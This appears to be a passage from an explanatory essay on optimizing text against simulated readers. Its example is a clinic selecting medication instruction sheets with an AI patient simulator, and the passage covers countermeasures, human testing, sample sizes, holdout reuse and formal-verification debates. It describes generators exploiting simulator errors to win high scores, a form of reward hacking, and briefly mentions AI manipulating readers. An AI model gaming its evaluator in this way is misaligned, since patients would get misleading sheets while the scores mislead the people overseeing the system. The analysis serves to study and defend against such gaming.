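The clinic can correct some errors by showing selected sheets to patients, adding their responses to the simulator's training data and retraining it. The clinic then uses the retrained simulator to select new sheets and repeats the process. A related method in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) trains the simulator to behave more like people, so that generators can't exploit tendencies such as agreeing with a model's mistakes.

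Selected sheets are especially useful as training data because they contain the errors that optimization finds. In the clinic's example, most sheets selected with best of 1,000 are exploits, but the clinic would need to test about 63 sheets selected with best of 16 to find one. The clinic can therefore use a wide search to choose sheets for a supervised comprehension test and a narrower one to choose sheets to print.

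Suppose there are ten kinds of exploit, each found in one draft in 10,000, and each round of refitting fixes one kind without affecting anything else. With best-of-1,000 selection, the expected true gain rises from −0.42 to 0.60 after five rounds and 1.88 after nine. If the clinic stops after five rounds, 39% of its selected sheets are still exploits.

Real retraining is unlikely to be this simple, because it also changes the scores of other texts. A simulator that learns to penalize a sheet for stating the dose nine times might start to overrate sheets that mention it only once, in the middle of a paragraph. The next search will find those sheets if they score highly. Patients won't have tested the new simulator's top-scoring sheets, so the clinic needs new human results after each round. Retraining therefore takes more of patients' time than any of the other methods.

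A small amount of reliable data may still help a lot. When the researchers in the maths experiment gave the evaluator the correct answers to 10% of the problems, accuracy remained stable during long training. With 1%, it declined only slightly. Because the generator was also the evaluator, what it learned from those problems could have improved its judgement of the rest. A separate simulator with fixed weights would not improve in this way. Patients' responses are also much noisier than answers to maths problems, so the clinic might need a larger share of reliable data.

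These methods can be combined, for example by quantilizing on the mean score of several simulators and refitting the simulators between rounds. The table shows which errors would remain with each method alone.

| Countermeasure | Error it addresses | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score of several simulators | Errors that differ between simulators | Shared errors, and very large errors by one simulator |
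| Lowest score of several simulators | Texts that fool only some of the simulators | Texts that fool all of them |
| Verbalized sampling | Repetition of one typical response | Misreadings the model never lists, and wrong probabilities |
| Co-training with several simulators | Strategies that work on only one simulator | Changes that take all the simulators further from people |
| Training on varied human behaviour | Simulated users who are too cooperative | Behaviour missing from the human data |
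| Smaller n or quantilization | Rare exploits | Faults that are common in the base distribution |
| KL penalty | Large average shifts away from the base distribution | Rare texts with extreme scores, unless scores are capped |
| Early stopping | Decline after the best point in training | Exploits already learned by that point, and the simulator's own errors |
| Refitting on selected texts | Errors that patients' responses have revealed | Errors in texts that the new simulator ranks highest |

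## Testing the selected text on real readers

Every countermeasure leaves some errors, so the clinic needs real patients to read the selected sheets. It should compare three sets of sheets: the ones it uses now, random drafts from the generator, and drafts that the simulator selected. The test has four steps:

1. The clinic picks several hundred prescriptions that played no part in building or tuning the simulator.
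2. For each prescription, it prepares the current sheet, one random draft, and the draft with the highest simulator score out of, say, 16.
3. Each patient reads one randomly chosen sheet and answers comprehension questions. Neither the patient nor the person marking the answers knows which set the sheet came from.
4. The clinic compares the average marks for the three sets with the marks that the simulator predicted.

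Suppose patients average 70 marks with the current sheets, 78 with random drafts and 77 with selected drafts. The selected drafts beat the current sheets by 7 marks, but the whole improvement came from the generator, and selection made the sheets slightly worse. The clinic would miss this if it tested only the current sheets and the selected drafts.

The test needs many prescriptions because a single selected sheet can be good or bad by luck. Testing one sheet on 500 patients shows how well that sheet works, but not whether the simulator tends to select good sheets.

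### Repeating the test with stronger selection

The clinic can check for overoptimization by repeating the test with the best of 1, 4, 16 and 64 drafts. If the simulator's score keeps rising while patients' results stay flat or fall, the clinic is selecting too hard. A shortfall at one level of selection is not enough to show this, because the regressional effect means patients will usually gain less than the simulator predicts even when selection helps.

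The table shows what the test would find, on average, if one draft in 1,000 or one in 100 were an exploit:

| Drafts | Score, 1 exploit in 1,000 | True gain, 1 exploit in 1,000 | Score, 1 exploit in 100 | True gain, 1 exploit in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 1.48 | 0.72 | 1.67 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 2.57 | 1.20 | 3.17 | 0.77 |
| 64 | 3.54 | 1.43 | 5.06 | −0.08 |

If one draft in 100 exploits the simulator, the test reveals the problem at 64 drafts. If one in 1,000 does, patients' results are still improving at 64, even though picking the best of 1,000 would do worse than picking a draft at random. The clinic should therefore test the strongest selection it plans to use. The ratio of true gain to score falls earlier than patients' results do, from 49% at 4 drafts to 40% at 64, but a small test may not detect such a change. If the generator is trained by reinforcement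 learning, the clinic can test versions saved at different points in training instead of the four batch sizes.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, try to forecast this curve before any optimization takes place. Their method needs a set of texts with a proxy score and at least two human ratings each. If d is the KL divergence, the forecast gain is

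A√d + Bd,

where A measures how strongly the human ratings rise with the score, and a negative B means that the gain starts to level off. In four tests, which used human ratings of summaries, translations and stories, adding B reduced the forecast error by 6% to 34%, though the smallest reduction could be chance.

The forecast takes only 300 extra judgements, one second rating for each of 300 texts, but it covers only very gentle optimization. Choi and colleagues checked it up to 0.1 nats, and even best of 2 usually reaches about 0.19. Only 4 of the 2,101 best-of-n cases they examined fell within the checked range. For stronger optimization, they recommend selecting less strongly, testing the selection method directly or not using the proxy. Like an ordinary accuracy test, a random set of 300 texts would probably miss a rare exploit.

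### How many readers the test needs

Suppose patients see a selected draft beside a random one and choose the clearer. If they prefer selected drafts with probability p, the number of independent comparisons needed to tell p from 50% is about

(0.98 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)².

To have an 80% chance of detecting a 56% preference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level, the clinic needs about 540 comparisons. It needs about 190 for a 60% preference and about 2,200 for a 53% preference.

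Several judgements from one person give less information than the same number from different people. If each person made five judgements with a correlation of 0.2 between them, the formula used for correlated simulators shows that the clinic would need about 970 judgements from 195 people to match 540 independent ones. Suh and colleagues had at least 90 people compare each pair of assistants over five or more turns. To account for the repeated judgements, they calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole conversations instead of single choices. Different people's judgements of the same sheet are also correlated, which is another reason to test many sheets.

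A comprehension test with separate groups needs more people. The clinic needs about 200 patients per group to detect a rise from 80% to 90% in the share who get the dose right, and about 900 per group to detect a rise from 80% to 85%.

Comparing levels of selection can be even harder. Suppose marks within each group have a standard deviation of 20, and one unit of true gain in the clinic's example equals 5 marks. Without exploits, about 160 patients per group are enough to detect the gain from 1 draft to 16, but detecting the further gain from 16 to 64 takes about 1,500. If one draft in 100 is an exploit, quality drops between 16 and 64 by more than it would have risen without exploits, and about 350 patients per group are enough to detect the drop. A small test can detect a severe decline, but it can't distinguish a slight decline from a slight improvement.

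Serious harm is usually too rare for such a test to measure. If none of 300 patients takes a dangerous dose after reading a sheet, the clinic can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%, because at a 1% rate a group of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one such patient. At that rate, 10,000 printed sheets could lead to 100 dangerous doses. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 patients with no bad outcome. If only 30 of the 300 patients have difficulty reading, the clinic can conclude only that the rate among patients like them is below about 9.5%.

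What the 1% limit covers also depends on how the clinic divides patients among sheets. If 300 patients read the same sheet, the limit applies to that sheet. If each patient reads a different selected sheet, the limit applies to the average across sheets selected this way, and a particular sheet could be much worse.

### What to measure

The simulator score and the main human result should measure the same reader response, or the clinic can't compare the predicted and observed gains. But selection can improve that response while making others worse, so the clinic also needs to measure responses that weren't used to select the text.

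The first test of a prescription sheet is whether real patients can answer new questions about it. If the simulated patient answered questions about the dose, real patients should also explain what they would do after missing a dose or when replacing a patch. They should answer in their own words, because a list of options can reveal a step that the sheet leaves out.

The clinic should also check what patients believe against the prescribing information and ask how sure they are. A patient who says "I don't know" may phone the pharmacist, while one who is confident and wrong probably won't. This check matters even more for persuasive text, where a false claim can increase the response the developer is selecting for. Researchers should ask shoppers to choose between two products and then say what each one does, and compare their answers with the product descriptions.

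Some effects appear only later. The clinic could phone patients after a week to ask what they took and whether the sheet left out anything they needed. A shop could record returns and ask buyers whether they would make the same choice again. If the selected pitches increase both purchases and regret, the rise in purchases does not benefit customers.

The test readers should resemble the people who will use the text. Volunteers who pretend to need a skin patch are in effect simulating patients, and they may read more carefully than a tired patient at home. Suh and colleagues reduced this problem by letting participants choose a writing topic they knew and asking them about their intended audience before they began. The clinic can recruit patients who are about to start the treatment, as long as a pharmacist corrects any misunderstanding before they go home. The clinic should decide in advance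 which subgroups to report and recruit enough people from each.

### Why test readers get used up

A patient who has read one version of the patch instructions may already know to remove the old patch, so each new version needs new readers. Even then, repeated testing weakens the evidence. If a useless change passes the test 5% of the time, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten useless changes will pass.

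Reusing recorded answers is riskier. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies this problem for holdout sets, the data that analysts set aside to test a model. A holdout set gives a fair estimate of accuracy if the analysts build the model without it. But once they adjust the model in response to the result, the next version depends on the holdout set too and can fit its accidental features. In an extreme case known as Freedman's paradox, an analyst picks variables that seem related to an outcome, fits a regression to the same data, and finds significant relationships where none exist.

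Dwork and colleagues propose limiting what an analyst learns from each test. Their Thresholdout algorithm compares a result on the training data with the same result on the holdout set. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. Otherwise, the algorithm returns the holdout result with random noise added. The number of tests the analyst can run grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, but the number of times the analyst can overfit grows only with the square of its size.

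A second method limits the result of each test to a yes-or-no answer. After k tests, at most 2ᵏ sequences of answers are possible, which limits how closely the next version can depend on the holdout set. If a test has a 0.1% chance of wrongly passing any fixed version, the risk for a version built after five answers is at most 3.2%, because there are 32 possible sequences. If the clinic learns only whether each version passed, and stops at the first pass, the only sequence that can precede a test is all fails. The total risk over ten tests is then at most 1%.

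These methods can help the clinic tune its simulator, since it can compare each new version with the same recorded answers. They can't test a new sheet, because nobody has read it yet. The clinic should set aside some prescriptions and some readers for one final test, and not change the sheets afterwards. If the sheets fail and the clinic revises them, it needs new readers for another final test.

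### Using simulators to save readers' time

A held-out simulator can screen drafts before patients see them. It is most useful if it comes from a different model family and was trained on different human data. If a draft scores well with the simulator used for optimization but badly with the held-out one, the clinic can discard it or have a person examine it. Suh and colleagues call testing with other simulators a "practical proxy" for testing with people.

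A good score from a held-out simulator can't replace the human test, since the assistant trained with the plain role-player improved with a held-out simulator but not with people. The simulator also stops being held out once the clinic uses it to reject drafts, because the remaining drafts were selected to suit both simulators. The clinic then needs a third simulator or people for a fresh check.

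Simulated answers can also reduce the number of patients needed without replacing them. Benomar, Al Marjani and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations*, build on a method called prediction-powered inference. The clinic would test n patients, simulate those patients as well as N others who haven't read the sheet, and estimate the average mark as

λ × (average prediction for the N others) + average of (actual mark − λ × predicted mark) for the n patients.

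The second part corrects the simulator's average error using real answers to the selected sheets. The weight λ, which the clinic estimates from the data, is close to zero if the predictions are useless. If r is the correlation between predicted and actual marks, the variance falls to 1 − r²/(1 + n/N) times its usual value. With ten simulated patients for every real one and a correlation of 0.5, about 420 real patients give the same precision as 540 without predictions. With a correlation of 0.2, the clinic still needs about 520.

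The same paper considers a simulator that predicts only which of two versions is better. A standard test at the 5% level allows a 2.5% chance of a false alarm in each direction. The paper's test allows more of the 5% in the predicted direction and less in the other, which makes an effect in the predicted direction easier to detect. This is risky when the aim is to find overoptimization, because the simulator will nearly always predict that the selected drafts are better. With 540 comparisons and three-quarters of the 5% in the predicted direction, the chance of detecting a 56% preference for the selected drafts rises from 80% to about 85%, but the chance of detecting an equally strong preference against them falls to 71%.

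### What a certificate could guarantee

Tests on a few hundred people can't rule out rare harm, which is one reason to want a proof. Suppose a verifier proves that, for a particular sheet x, the probability that a simulated patient takes a dangerous dose is at most δ. Let e(x) be the amount by which the simulator underestimates the real probability for that sheet. Then

real harm ≤ δ + e(x).

The proof covers only δ. The clinic can measure the simulator's average error on random drafts, but that average doesn't limit e(x) for a sheet that the generator found by searching. An average error of 0.1 percentage points could mean that the simulator is off by 0.1 points on every draft, or that it is exactly right on 999 drafts in 1,000 and predicts no harm from the other one, which harms everyone who reads it. A generator that rewrites its drafts until one passes the verifier could end up with a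 draft like that one.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes the same problem for AI systems that act in the physical world, where optimization can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically.

Best-of-n makes any text at most n times as common, so it can multiply the average error by at most n. If the error averages 0.1 points on random drafts, it averages at most 1.6 points on sheets selected with best of 16, but the average could reach 100 points with best of 1,000. The error on a single sheet could be larger than the average, even with best of 16.

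Measuring large errors as well as average ones doesn't solve the problem. *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (2025) gives statistical guarantees about how far a simulator departs from people, including in its worst cases. The clinic might learn, for example, that the error is below 2 points on 99% of drafts. But the method assumes later cases come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Even if they do, a batch of 100 drafts has a 63% chance of containing at least one from the worst 1%.

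The clinic can instead measure the error on selected sheets by giving them to patients. If 300 patients read 300 different selected sheets and none takes a dangerous dose, the average rate of real harm is probably below 1%. This limit comes from the patients alone, so it would be the same without the proof, and lowering δ from 0.1% to 0.001% wouldn't improve it. A proof about the simulator is useful only if something other than testing also limits e(x).

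### Whether anyone can bound how readers respond

Dalrymple and colleagues, who support guaranteed-safe AI, propose a conservative world model that covers every effect that matters for safety and, where feasible, overestimates the range of things that could happen. They suggest modelling each person as a set of possible behaviours, an approach that could be applied to readers. They argue that testing also depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. In their example, a self-driving car completes a million miles safely, but the result may no longer hold if human drivers start driving more aggressively around such cars.

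They also argue that an AI system could carry out complicated dangerous plans only if accurate models of the world were possible. By the same argument, an AI could reliably manipulate readers only if it could predict them. But its predictions might come from a black-box model, which nobody could inspect or prove conservative.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) makes uncertainty explicit by weighing many theories of how the world works against the evidence. It then bounds the probability of harm using the theory with the most worrying combination of plausibility and predicted harm. The bound holds with a chosen probability if the true theory is among those considered, but it can be very cautious. Suppose the clinic gives the true theory a prior probability of 1% and accepts a 5% risk that the bound fails. A theory that now has a probability of only 0.1%, but predicts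 harm to 5% of patients, then raises the bound to 10%. If no theory includes patients who leave the old patch on, the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

Critics doubt that anyone can build such a model of people. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson considers a proof that a chatbot's answer will not misinform anyone. The recipient could post the answer online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so the developer can't know whose minds to model. Dickson also gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers formally verified its software but not the physical landing, and software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. A proof about a simulated patient likewise doesn't cover the real patient.

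Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even when a proof holds relative to a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, writes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be correct without being exact. For example, it might establish that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting its value. Ammann also recommends monitoring a system in use and switching to a safer one if reality departs from the model. The clinic could watch for patients who run out of tablets early and return to its old sheets if many do. But Ammann concedes that the approach isn't promising for safe chatbots and is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. In the comments, a reader asks how anyone could produce a sound overestimate of human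 psychology.

It is easy to build a model of patients that is sound but useless. A model in which patients might do anything covers every real patient, but no sheet can pass, because a patient might swallow the whole bottle whatever is written on the sheet. To approve any sheet, the clinic has to rule out some behaviour or limit how common it can be in the model. Each of these restrictions is an assumption about real patients, and if the only evidence for it is that none of 300 patients behaved that way, up to 1% of patients still might.

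A printed sheet is an easier case than a chatbot. The text is fixed, the clinic knows who will receive it, and the clinic needs to limit how many patients make mistakes, not predict what each patient will do. Ammann's reservation is about human actions that do not average out, but misreadings of a widely used sheet may average out well enough for the clinic to estimate their rate. Patients still have to read the sheet first, so the clinic has no guarantee for a new one.

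In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro suggests designing systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones. The clinic could do this by letting the generator choose only among wordings that patients have already read. With three wordings for each of six instructions, it would need to test 18 sentences, which can form 729 different sheets. It would still have to assume that patients who understand a sentence on its own also understand it next to the other five.
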